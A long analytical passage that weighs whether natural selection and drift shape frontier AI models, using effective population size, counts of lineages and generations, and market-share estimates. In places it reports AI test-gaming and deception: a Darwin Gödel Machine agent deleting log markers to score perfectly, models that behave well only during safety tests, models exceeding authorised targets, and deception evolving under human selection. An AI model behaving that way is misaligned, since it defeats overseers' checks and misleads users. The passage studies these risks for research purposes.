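Hendrycks's paper does not estimate the size of the advantages, so the claim that risk arguments rely on small ones is hard to check against it. The economist Tyler Cowen made a related complaint in April 2023 in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, where he wrote that he did not understand why Hendrycks found the paper so forceful and asked for "an actual model". Cowen pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models, and that Hendrycks was putting the probability of doom above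 80%.

Cowen wanted any model to assume that people will, at least early on, reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as when users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubted that most people would choose ruthless assistants, since they do not look for ruthless employees. He also wanted any model to assume that people can manage AIs with incentives, much as an employer uses a contract, and can stop investing in AIs that do no useful work.

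Cowen did not mention population size, but to build a model, Hendrycks would have had to choose one, along with a selective advantage and a number of generations. The formal models published since then provide much of what Cowen asked for. Ely and Szentes include buyers who avoid machines they recognise as selfish, and Lo and Zhao include rewards for helpful behaviour. But these models assume infinite populations, so they do not test the small-numbers argument.

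If Cowen is right about pleasing users, many of the advantages large enough to outweigh drift belong to traits that users want. This would be reassuring only to the extent that users can tell a useful model from one that just seems useful.

### When one round is enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a serious objection in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. He accepted that Yudkowsky's conditions might be necessary for evolving complex structures, but argued that selection could have important effects without creating them. He imagined nanobots that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. A mutation disables the circuit in one nanobot's descendants, which keep copying themselves. One step of selection is enough for a disaster because the machinery for copying already exists.

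If the normal nanobots have stopped and the mutants double in number each generation, the mutants grow from one in a million to half the population in about 20 generations. Yudkowsky's encrypted instructions would reduce this risk by making a working mutant very unlikely to appear, but they would do little to contain one that did.

Bostrom's other example was a race to colonise space, which he took from the economist Robin Hanson. Colonisers that burn resources to expand as fast as possible might be very rare at first and still eventually dominate the frontier. This also requires no new complexity, but the time it takes matters more than it does for the nanobots. Lo and Zhao show that the expected time for a rare type to catch up is at least the logarithm of its initial disadvantage, divided by its advantage in log growth. The table applies this rule to a type that starts at one-thousandth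 of its rival's numbers and has a constant advantage, ignoring drift.

| Advantage per generation | Generations needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| 1% | 694 |
| 10% | 72 |
| 100% | 10 |
| 900% | 3 |

After a dozen generations, a coloniser with a 1% advantage would still be far behind its rivals, whereas a nanobot that doubles each generation while its rivals don't grow would have overtaken them. Bostrom's objection therefore refutes the assumption that danger requires small advantages to accumulate, but it does not affect the drift threshold. Müller and colleagues' variants that evade safety checks are the AI counterpart of the nanobots, since passing a check that stops nine in ten rivals gives a variant a 900% advantage over them.

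Selection cannot favour the dangerous variant until it exists, however, and a small population is less likely to produce it. Suppose each new frontier model has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of carrying such a variant. The chance that at least one model in a generation of ten carries it is about 1%, rising to about 11% over a dozen generations. Among a million independently modified models, at least one would almost certainly carry it. These odds assume that variants arise at random. If a training method that every developer uses produces the trait, all ten models may acquire it at once. That would be dangerous even though selection could not act on the trait, since the models would not differ in it.

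### Building and sorting

Yudkowsky and Bostrom can both be right because they are discussing different tasks. Yudkowsky is discussing how to build a complex adaptation from small random changes, which takes far more than a dozen generations because many parts have to arise and spread, often one after another. Bostrom is discussing selection among variants that already exist, which can take a single generation if the difference between them is large enough.

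Most adaptation in AI comes from developers and training. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares populations that adapt by selection alone with populations whose members also learn and pass on what they learn. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour starts out rare, because it can only increase the share of individuals that already have that behaviour. With inherited learning, the time needed no longer depends on how rare the behaviour was at the start. Agents that also generate and test several variants of themselves adapt even faster if learning is effective enough.

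A model would need considerable ability to recognise safety tests and behave well only during them. A dozen rounds of selection by commercial failure could not build that ability from random changes. But training for general capability might produce it in one model, and if developers released only models that passed the tests, a single round of release decisions could favour that model. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's own comparison of bits, in which one more bit is enough to choose between two complicated alternatives once human design has supplied them.

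The effect of selection among lineages also depends on whether the rivals would have acquired the same traits without it. Gilestro ran a small test with three lineages of language models, which each learned six skills over six generations. In one version, he replaced the lowest-scoring lineage with a copy of the highest-scoring one after every generation. This raised average accuracy early on, but by the end, lineages that never merged with one another reached 80.4% with selection and 79.6% without it. Selection added little because every lineage would have learned every skill anyway. Three lineages are too few to show what happens when competitors pursue different goals, but the result fits a field in which rivals soon learn to do the same things.

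## The case that developers' choices matter more than chance

Engineers decide what to change in each new model and which candidates to keep, so a company's next model is not a random draw from the previous generation. The small-numbers argument overlooks this by treating frontier models like scarce organisms. If engineers' decisions determine how AI systems turn out, N_e is the wrong quantity to focus on, and a forecast should start from what developers aim for and how well they can measure it.

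### How Darwinian AI development is

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich developed this argument in *The Selfish Machine?* as a response to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that very different processes can meet them too. They therefore use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's scale, which runs from paradigmatic to marginal cases of Darwinian evolution. In a paradigmatic population, variation is plentiful, copying is faithful but not perfect, and small changes in traits usually make small differences to success. Marginal cases include empires, which grow without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses, which reproduce without mutating.

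Godfrey-Smith's scale also measures how much an individual's success depends on its own characteristics rather than on accident. By that measure, a population in which drift dominates is only marginally Darwinian, so Boudry and Friederich agree with the small-numbers argument on this point.

Boudry and Friederich put more weight on direction, which enters AI development in two ways. Engineers partly understand what a change will do, much as aircraft designers can rely on aerodynamics, so the variation they introduce is directed. People also choose which systems survive. Boudry and Friederich consider this selection more consequential, because even if every change were random, the aims of the people choosing would determine which traits spread.

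Directed variation belongs to the transmission part of the Price equation and does not require one lineage to displace another. If every developer trains its next model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, the average model changes even though all lineages survive, regardless of N_e. Choosing survivors, by contrast, is selection, so drift can still interfere, but developers can make the selection coefficient very large. Discarding every candidate that fails a test gives failure a coefficient of −1, which in magnitude is ten times the drift threshold for an effective population of ten.

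### Domestication as the better analogy

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks moves between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which also covers dog breeding, to show that AI evolves. But his prediction of selfish AI depends on blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from reproducing.

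Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated while people control its reproduction and feral once it escapes that control. Current AI is domesticated by this criterion, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

Biologists disagree about what domestication is. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) reject the common assumption that domestic species are simply those under human control. They also find that no earlier definition reliably separates domestic from non-domestic populations. The argument about AI can be made without the term, but only by establishing who selects and for what.

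Competition between companies does not necessarily reward dangerous products. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became safer in a competitive market because passengers wanted safety and regulators demanded it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. The comparison is weaker where harm is hard to see. A plane crash is public, but people misled by an AI system may never find out. In Ely and Szentes's model, poor visibility let selfish machines spread.

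Boudry and Friederich share Hendrycks's expectation that AI systems would seek dominance and resist being switched off, but only if the systems reproduced without human supervision and competed for survival and resources over many generations. They add that AI evolution would not necessarily be blind even outside human control, since sufficiently intelligent systems might plan their own successors.

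A capable system might also fake docility while people still controlled its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with a motive to fake docility must already be selfish, so the scenario assumes what it is meant to explain. For selection to produce selfishness, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. Their reply concerns the origin of selfishness, and they accept that deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe without natural selection.

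### The exchange in PNAS

In their April 2026 paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry criticised the domestication analogy as too reassuring. Boudry answered in an essay, then condensed it into a commentary for the same journal. *Domesticated, not feral*, as the commentary was titled, called their view of "how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime" overstated. The three replied in July.

On feral AI, Boudry concedes that someone will probably release self-replicating systems at some point, by accident or on purpose, and that imperfect control would favour those that escape it. But he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe. In a follow-up, *What Does AI Want?*, he also accepts that developers will probably have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, and that this is "not without risk". He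 still regards this as domestication, because breeders worked that way for millennia before anyone understood genetics.

Boudry objected to the April paper's question of whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". He argued that the coronavirus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, which AI lacks. In their reply, Müller and colleagues accepted that the virus had evolved in the wild and that evolvable AI "may just be at the first steps", but wrote that their comparison was about regulating known dangers in advance. They also allowed that deception might come from training rather than evolution, but argued that it could still give AI systems leverage over people. A system might use that leverage to gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation, which would make uncontrolled evolution possible.

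The two sides recommend similar policies. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction. They disagree about whether selecting for intelligence undermines that control. Boudry argues that it need not, citing chess programs, which decades of selection made far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. Chess programs are weak evidence about current agents, though, because they can only choose moves, while agents can write code and operate other computers.

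Boudry also argues that a desire for dominance must either be programmed directly or arise from "thousands of generations of blind selection", and in a follow-up he writes of millions of rounds. Frontier AI has gone through far fewer generations than either figure, but his argument omits training, which can produce behaviour that nobody programmed and that did not arise from selection between rival models. Boudry would answer that deception learned in training is only apparent, because the model's own propagation does not depend on the outcome. He grants that the appearance can be worrying enough, and the distinction does not help a person whom the model misleads.

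### Three ways to adapt

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, which Lo and Zhao completed in November 2026, makes it possible to put numbers on the difference between selection and directed change. In their model, the environment takes one of two states in each generation, and every individual chooses one of two actions. Those whose action fits the state leave m offspring each and the others leave none. Members of a lineage inherit a probability f of choosing the first action. If the first state occurs with probability p, the lineage's expected log growth per generation is

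log m + p·log f + (1 − p)·log(1 − f).

This is highest at f = p. A lineage whose members all chose the likelier action would die out the first time the other state occurred. Lo and Zhao measure maladaptation by growth regret, the expected log growth that a lineage loses by departing from the optimum:

R = p·log(p/f) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

The formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For small errors, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error removes about three quarters of the regret.

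In the main example, p shifts permanently from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that is now best. The rest keep the old behaviour, which lowers their growth per generation by about 8%.

Under Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviour never changes, so the population adapts only as the well-adapted lineage outgrows the other. For a very rare lineage, the expected wait is roughly log(1/q)/Δ, where q is its initial share and Δ is its advantage in log growth. Δ is 0.081 here, so each tenfold reduction in the initial share adds about 28 generations, and the wait has no upper limit. If nobody has the best behaviour at the start, the population never adapts, because the model has no mutation.

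In Lamarckian evolution, named after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. In this version, learning closes a fixed fraction λ of the remaining gap in each generation, and descendants inherit the improvement. If λ is 10%, the gap shrinks to 0.9^t of its original size after t generations, and regret falls to about 1% of its starting value in 22 generations. A badly adapted lineage can improve without being replaced by a better one, so the population adapts even if no lineage had the best behaviour at the start.

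Agent-directed evolution adds a search step, in which an agent produces one or more variants of itself each generation. Each variant closes a random part of the remaining gap, up to 50% in the example. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before. The table gives the average number of generations in Lo and Zhao's simulations.

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
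|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Adding search to learning always raises the long-run speed in this model. Learning beats selection alone only if λ exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), which is 7.8% in the example, so the assumed 10% is just high enough. The same ranking holds for expected times if the target is strict enough. With a λ of 1%, learning would need 223 generations to remove 99% of the regret, while selection alone would need 145.

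Among ten frontier lineages, a behaviour is either absent or present in at least one in ten, so it cannot be as rare as one in 10,000. In an illustrative case where one lineage has the best behaviour and gains 8% per generation on the others, the behaviour needs about 27 generations to reach half the population, ignoring drift. Learning that closes 10% of the remaining gap to that behaviour each generation closes 72% of the original gap within a dozen generations, in every lineage, even if none had the behaviour at first. As the lineages become more alike, which ones survive matters less, so drift has less effect.

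This is a strong reason to think N_e matters little for traits that developers deliberately improve. But Lo and Zhao assume lineages large enough to ignore drift, so they do not test how much chance matters. They also assume at this stage that all learning and search move behaviour in the right direction.

### When the target is wrong

Lo and Zhao then drop the assumption about direction, so that the evaluator favours variants close to a mistaken target and learning moves towards that target too. The agent approaches the mistaken target as fast as it would approach the correct one with a correct evaluator, and producing more variants only makes it reach the wrong behaviour sooner.

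If the best behaviour is 60% but the evaluator aims for 50%, the agent settles at 50% and still loses about 2% of its growth per generation, a quarter of its original loss. In the model, selection eventually corrects this because individuals that kept to 60% outgrow the rest. But with a 2% advantage, they would take about 460 generations on average to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. Among ten lineages, a 2% advantage is well below the drift threshold, so chance would largely decide whether the correct behaviour survived. Population size therefore matters again when developers aim at the wrong target, because only selection can correct the error.

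Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite themselves. The evaluation used markers in a log to detect when an agent only pretended to use a tool. One descendant earned a perfect score by removing the markers.

Developers may also let AI systems design their own successors but keep control over which ones survive. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case, with people deciding how much computing power each system's descendants receive. The possible programs form a branching tree, and a lineage never returns to an earlier design. A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do, including their ability to design successful descendants in turn. Suppose one program leaves three successors, and every later program in its line leaves one. Another program leaves one successor,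 and every later program in its line leaves two. By the third generation, the second line is larger, with four programs to the first line's three.

Without further assumptions, fitness in this model need not rise and can fall towards zero. It converges on the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing an exact copy of itself that goes on copying itself unchanged. Fitness here means fitness as people measure it, and Harris shows that if both real usefulness and deception add to a program's score, the population evolves both, even though people control reproduction throughout. This is the kind of reason that Boudry and Friederich said was missing. Boudry argues that developers retrain models when they find deception, so deception reduces a model's chance of leaving successors. Even if that is true of the deception they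 find, undetected deception can still increase that chance.

Harris recommends allocating computing power by objective performance on well-defined tasks rather than by human judgement, which would remove the opportunity to flatter a judge. This change would not have helped with the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the agent defeated a check of its logs. Harris also tracks expected proportions in a population without drift, so the result concerns the direction of selection but not how strong it is relative to chance.

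### Traits nobody measures

Selection for one trait can change others. Boudry and Friederich mention that potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous plants, apparently by reactivating a dormant gene. They argue that such accidents give no reason to expect selfishness in particular. That seems right, but the accidents show that breeders can control reproduction without controlling every trait.

Suppose a company trains ten candidate models, keeps the one with the best benchmark score and builds the next ten from it. The candidates also vary in a trait the company doesn't test, such as a readiness to mislead users. Each new model's level of this trait varies around its parent's with a standard deviation of one unit. If scores follow a normal distribution, the winner scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the trait has a correlation of 0.3 with the score, selecting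 on the score alone raises the trait by nearly half a unit per round, or about 5.5 units over a dozen rounds.

If the trait is uncorrelated with the score, it has no expected direction, but it still takes a random step of about one unit each round. After a dozen rounds, it is typically about 3.5 units from where it began. All ten successors descend from one parent, so N_e for this trait is 1. The unequal success that produces selection on the benchmark also produces drift in everything unrelated to it. Choosing survivors more strictly therefore gives developers more control over what they measure, but also increases drift in unrelated traits.

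Having several companies limits the effect on the field as a whole. If ten of them went through this process independently, the average of the untested trait would typically move by only about 1.1 units. That protection would disappear if they all copied the same winner. Developers can also notice a large change and start testing for it.

Rare failures are the hardest to notice. If a model fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. A developer comparing ten candidates would then usually have no evidence about which to discard.

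## How many frontier lineages and generations there are

The small-numbers argument assumes about ten lineages and a dozen generations. Public records support both figures, but only under particular ways of counting. Since March 2023, for example, the GPT lineage has had 59 named text models but only four major versions.

### Lineages at or near the frontier

At least nine lineages were at or near the frontier in late 2026. The Chinese families among them (DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM) are largely open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights for others to run and modify. New versions appear every few months, so some version counts are lower bounds.

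| Lineage | Developer | First release | Major versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI | 2018 | 6 |
| Claude | Anthropic | March 2023 | 5 |
| Gemini | Google | December 2023 | 4 |
| Grok | xAI | November 2023 | at least 4 |
| Llama, later Muse | Meta | February 2023 | at least 5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | November 2023 | at least 4 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 2023 | at least 3 |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 2023 | at least 2 |
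| GLM | Zhipu AI | 2022 | at least 5 |

A stricter definition of the frontier would leave three lineages. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places on its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

A looser definition could use the amount of computation used in training. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts more than 30 publicly announced models, as of June 2025, that took over 10^25 floating-point operations to train. GPT-4 was the first, in March 2023. Epoch AI made the count by searching the releases of seven developers with enough hardware for such training. Three of them, Microsoft, NVIDIA and ByteDance, are not in the table, and adding them would bring the number of lineages to twelve.

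Training compute does not reliably identify frontier models. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that line, including some that advanced the frontier (reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). A threshold of 10^26 would therefore exclude much of one of the three leading lineages.

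### Three ways to count generations

The three leading lineages show how much the choice of unit matters. The table counts releases up to late November 2026.

| Lineage | Latest release | Named text models | Major versions | Pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, since GPT-3.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, 17 November | 59 | 4 | roughly 11 to 13 |
| Claude | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | 37 | 5 | unknown, but fewer than 37 |
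| Gemini | Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November | at least 22 | 4 | unknown |

The counts of GPT and Claude models come from endoflife.date, a site that volunteers can edit. It lists 98 OpenAI models, or 59 without those for images, video, speech, moderation and text embeddings. The Gemini count starts with the 19 cards for text models in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* adds Gemini 4 Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen. The total of 22 is a minimum because one card covers several sizes of Gemini 1.0. *Google DeepMind Gemini*, a reference page on the model, lists four sizes.

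Counting named releases overstates the number of generations because many releases belong to the same generation. Four of the 37 Claude models were all released on 14 March 2023. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *Changelog* describes as a tool for investigating software vulnerabilities, is a specialised relative of GPT-6, not its successor. Following one product line gives a better idea of how often one model replaces another. Anthropic's Opus line has had nine models, and therefore eight replacements, from Opus 3 in March 2024 to Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

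Major versions are easy to count, but developers decide when to change the number. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* describes Fable 5 as the start of its "5th model generation". Three months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced another new family, Claude 5.5, without changing the major version. Version numbers do not track the scale of training either. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because better methods in the later stages made up for a smaller first stage.

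The first stage of training, pretraining, teaches a model to predict text and produces a base model. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the base model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. They can repeat this second stage on an old base model, so a new release does not require a new pretraining run.

OpenAI's scientist Jakub Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other AI techniques harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. This is a case for treating pretraining as the more basic unit, though he did not have evolution in mind. He published the loss, a measure of prediction error, for a series of OpenAI base models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, counted 13 models since GPT-3.5, or one every four to five months. Thirteen models in a single line of descent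 would be twelve generations, which is the best match for the "dozen" in the small-numbers argument.

Some of the 13 may share a base model. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), reports a loss of about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, and about 0.902 for o3. If all three came from one pretraining run, the total would fall to 11. OpenAI may also have pretrained smaller models that are not among the 13. Among Anthropic's models, the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the later 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses, which suggests that all three came from one base model.

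Yet models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly. On Anthropic's capability index, the three Sonnets scored 130, 133 and 140, while GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which is also where models learn to be honest and harmless. Someone studying the evolution of sycophancy or deception would therefore miss important changes by counting only pretraining runs. For those traits, each new round of reinforcement learning is a better unit, although developers rarely publish how many they complete.

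### Why releases make a poor clock

Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. The last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, scored one point higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis' index and cost about 17% less per task. Google's announcement, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), also emphasised the lower cost. At that rate of release, a lineage would produce about 300 models in ten years. If most of them resembled Neon, most would be small adjustments to price and performance, and many would be sold side by side.

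Other releases change behaviour considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, did so in none. A simple count of releases gives the same weight to a price change as to the removal of a dangerous tendency.

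The pace of releases has also varied. Anthropic released nine of the listed Claude models in 2023, six in 2024, seven in 2025 and 15 in the first eleven months of 2026. Google released its mid-sized Flash models even faster, with Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September. It redirected requests from 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash on 8 October, eight weeks after 3.7 Flash was released.

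Faster progress can come from larger improvements in each generation as well as from more frequent generations. Cotra and colleagues found that pretraining loss, measured as the logarithm of the perplexity OpenAI published, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At those rates, it fell further in nine months of 2026 than in the previous three years. OpenAI did not produce base models seven times as often in that time, so each new one must have improved much more than before.

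Generations also overlap, unlike those in the Wright–Fisher model. On 26 November 2026, customers could still use 18 of the 37 Claude models. Anthropic had retired the other 19 between 12 and 25 months after release. At that rate, the models on sale have been fully replaced only about two to four times since March 2023. Official replacements also skip generations. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Opus 4.8 as the replacement for Claude Opus 3, though it came six models later in the same line.

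### Models missing from public lists

Public lists mostly contain models that people outside the company can use. endoflife.date leaves out OpenAI's previews, including GPT-4.5, and its Claude list omits Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available only to selected organisations. Fully internal models are harder to find. 机器之心 noted that Anthropic's published loss curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored far above Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's strongest public model. OpenAI's curve also includes an unreleased model from November.

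Unreleased models could be uncounted generations in a lineage. A developer can use an internal model to write training data or code for the next public model, which then inherits some of the internal model's traits. An outside observer would then count one generation where there were two. If the internal model has no successors, it adds a candidate but not a generation.

Developers seldom announce failed training runs, and this omission is more serious for anyone trying to measure selection. If a company makes ten pretraining runs over several years and abandons five, a public list will include only the five successes. The list might give the right number of generations, but it would contain no information about how the successes differed from the failures, because selection between runs took place before release.

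### Effective population size among developers

Estimating N_e requires an assumption about which lineages leave descendants. One possibility is that each new frontier model draws its traits from existing lineages in proportion to their share of compute or usage, which might happen if developers imitated whatever was most common. Under that assumption, N_e is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, the formula from the discussion of unequal reproduction. The shares in the first three rows below are hypothetical.

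| Assumption about ten lineages | N_e | Drift threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10 | 10% |
| Shares of 30%, 25% and 20%, with seven others splitting the rest equally | 5 | 20% |
| Shares of 50%, 30% and 10%, with seven others splitting the rest equally | 2.8 | 35% |
| One lineage fails per generation and a spin-off from another replaces it | 45 | 2% |

The first three rows give an N_e of roughly 3 to 10 and a drift threshold of 10% to 35%. Adding the other three developers that Epoch AI searched would lower the threshold to 8% if all twelve lineages had equal shares, and would barely change it if the newcomers had small shares. The more the leaders owe their large shares to heritable advantages instead of luck, the closer N_e is to the figure for equal lineages.

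The last row assumes instead that companies mostly replace their own models. If every lineage left exactly one successor, no two successors would share a parent, so N_e would be infinite and there would be no drift between lineages. If one lineage fails and another produces a spin-off in each generation, one of the 45 possible pairs of successors shares a parent, so N_e is 45. This weakens drift but does not make selection strong, because only one of the ten places goes to a different lineage in each generation.

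The field's history so far is closer to the last row. Seven of the nine lineages in the table began in 2023, and none has ended. The clearest exit is Inflection, which trained one of the early large models and lost two of its three co-founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. Some apparent exits are only changes of name. Meta moved from Llama to Muse, and Google had earlier replaced PaLM with Gemini. Whether these count as new lineages depends on how much of the old data, methods and goals the developers kept.

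There have been almost no exits, so competition between companies has had few chances to remove a variant, by selection or by luck. Traits could still spread through imitation, in which case the share-based estimates apply. Those estimates are therefore more useful for asking whether a tendency will become common across the frontier, and a range of 3 to 10 seems reasonable.

Early bottlenecks could lower the estimate. When GPT-4 appeared, it had taken more computing power to train than any other known model. If the number of lineages at the frontier in four successive periods was 1, 3, 6 and 10, the harmonic mean is only 2.5. This figure makes sense only if later developers took most of their methods from the first lineage, because developers who entered with their own methods brought new variation.

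Retirement is also less final than extinction, because a variant withdrawn from the market may still exist in storage. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models and hopes to make past models available again.

### Ten years ahead

The simplest projection assumes a constant pace. Between the first and latest major versions in the public record since 2023, Anthropic took about 10 months per version, Google about 11 and OpenAI about 21. OpenAI's base models came every four to five months. The table projects these intervals, and the average rates of named releases, over ten years. Its second row assumes that every interval becomes one-seventh as long, the same factor by which OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. The third row keeps the present pace but reduces the field to three lineages, with either equal shares or shares of 80%, 10% and 10%.

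| Scenario | Major versions | Pretraining runs | Named releases | N_e | Drift threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant pace | 6–12 | about 27 | 70–160 | 3–10 | 10–35% |
| Seven times faster | 40–87 | about 190 | 500–1,100 | 3–10 | 10–35% |
| Consolidation to three | 6–12 | about 27 | 70–160 | 1.5–3 | 33–66% |

A faster pace is plausible because AI already does part of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as beginning to automate more of the process of building their successors. The company proposes tracking how much of its research AI performs and how it allocates its computing power. Computing power matters here because automated researchers still need hardware to train new models. They might also use their speed to improve each model more rather than to train more models.

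If the speed-up compounded, so that a lineage had about 2.7 pretraining runs in the first year and the number doubled each year, it would pass through about 2,800 runs in ten years. Half of them would come in the final year, about one every six hours. A "generation" would then have to be a small edit to an existing model, as in Hendrycks's million-generation scenario.

Frontier AI development could consolidate without any company failing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If two developers started with equal budgets and grew at those rates for three years, the faster-growing one would account for about 70% of their combined spending, and the pair's effective size would fall from 2 to 1.7. Neither rate can last long,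 since three years of fourfold growth would bring Anthropic's spending to about $2.5 trillion a year.

The number of developers could also grow as the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls. Twenty equal lineages would lower the drift threshold to 5%. Epoch AI has projected how many models will pass a given compute threshold, but one company can account for many of those models, so the projections do not determine the number of lineages.

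The generation count depends most on whether AI-run research makes the pace compound, which would raise the count from 27 pretraining runs to 2,800. The unit counted matters next most, since counts of major versions and named releases differ by up to about 27-fold at the present pace. Neither affects the drift threshold, which depends on N_e. With an N_e of 5, drift carries a common variant to fixation or loss within roughly five to ten generations, so selection can act further over the hundreds that follow only if new variants keep arising. A threshold far below 10% would require many more frontier developers, very little turnover among them, or a different unit, such as derivative models or running copies.

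## How large the selective advantages are

The small-numbers argument applies only to small selective advantages, so whether it applies to AI models depends on how large s is for them. Estimating s requires deciding what counts as reproduction for a model.

### Three measures of success

A model's selective advantage can be measured by its share of use (the proportion of users, conversations or traffic it receives), its survival (the time before its developer retires it) or its influence on successors (how much later models take from its weights, data, methods or goals). Only influence corresponds to the selection coefficient (s) in population genetics, which is based on numbers of descendants. Developers do not publish a measure of influence, so estimates have to use share of use or survival instead.

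The substitutes can mislead. For example, an internal model can have successors without ever having customers, and a model can have a short life because its developer improves on it quickly. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship of May 2024, spent 641 days in ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 spent at most seven months there. It came out after GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, and it left on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Its shorter run isn't evidence that later models inherited less from it than from GPT-4o.

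A model's share of use depends heavily on whether it is the default. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. When GPT-5 replaced it, most users changed models without choosing to.

### Estimating s from market shares

In the Wright–Fisher model, selection multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1 + s in each generation. If two lineages have shares a and b now, and a′ and b′ one generation later, then

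s = (a′/b′) / (a/b) − 1.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* reports figures from the web analytics company Similarweb. ChatGPT fell from 77.6% to 53.7% of visits to the major chatbots' websites, while Gemini rose from 7.3% to 26.7%. The ratio of Gemini to ChatGPT rose 5.3-fold, from 0.094 to 0.497. If the year contains k generations, s is the k-th root of 5.3, minus 1, which is 4.3 if a generation lasts a year.

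The table gives illustrative values for three lineages relative to ChatGPT. A one-year generation is close to the interval between major versions at Google and Anthropic, a 4.5-month generation is OpenAI's interval between base models, and a one-month generation is roughly the interval between named releases.

| Lineage | Change in ratio to ChatGPT over the year | s, generation of a year | s, generation of 4.5 months | s, generation of a month |
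|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | × 5.3 | 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Claude | × 8.3 | 7.3 | 1.2 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek | × 0.96 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.003 |

Gemini's and Claude's advantages are far above the 10% drift threshold for ten equal lineages, or only just above it if every named release counts as a generation. DeepSeek's disadvantage is so small that it could come from rounding in the published shares.

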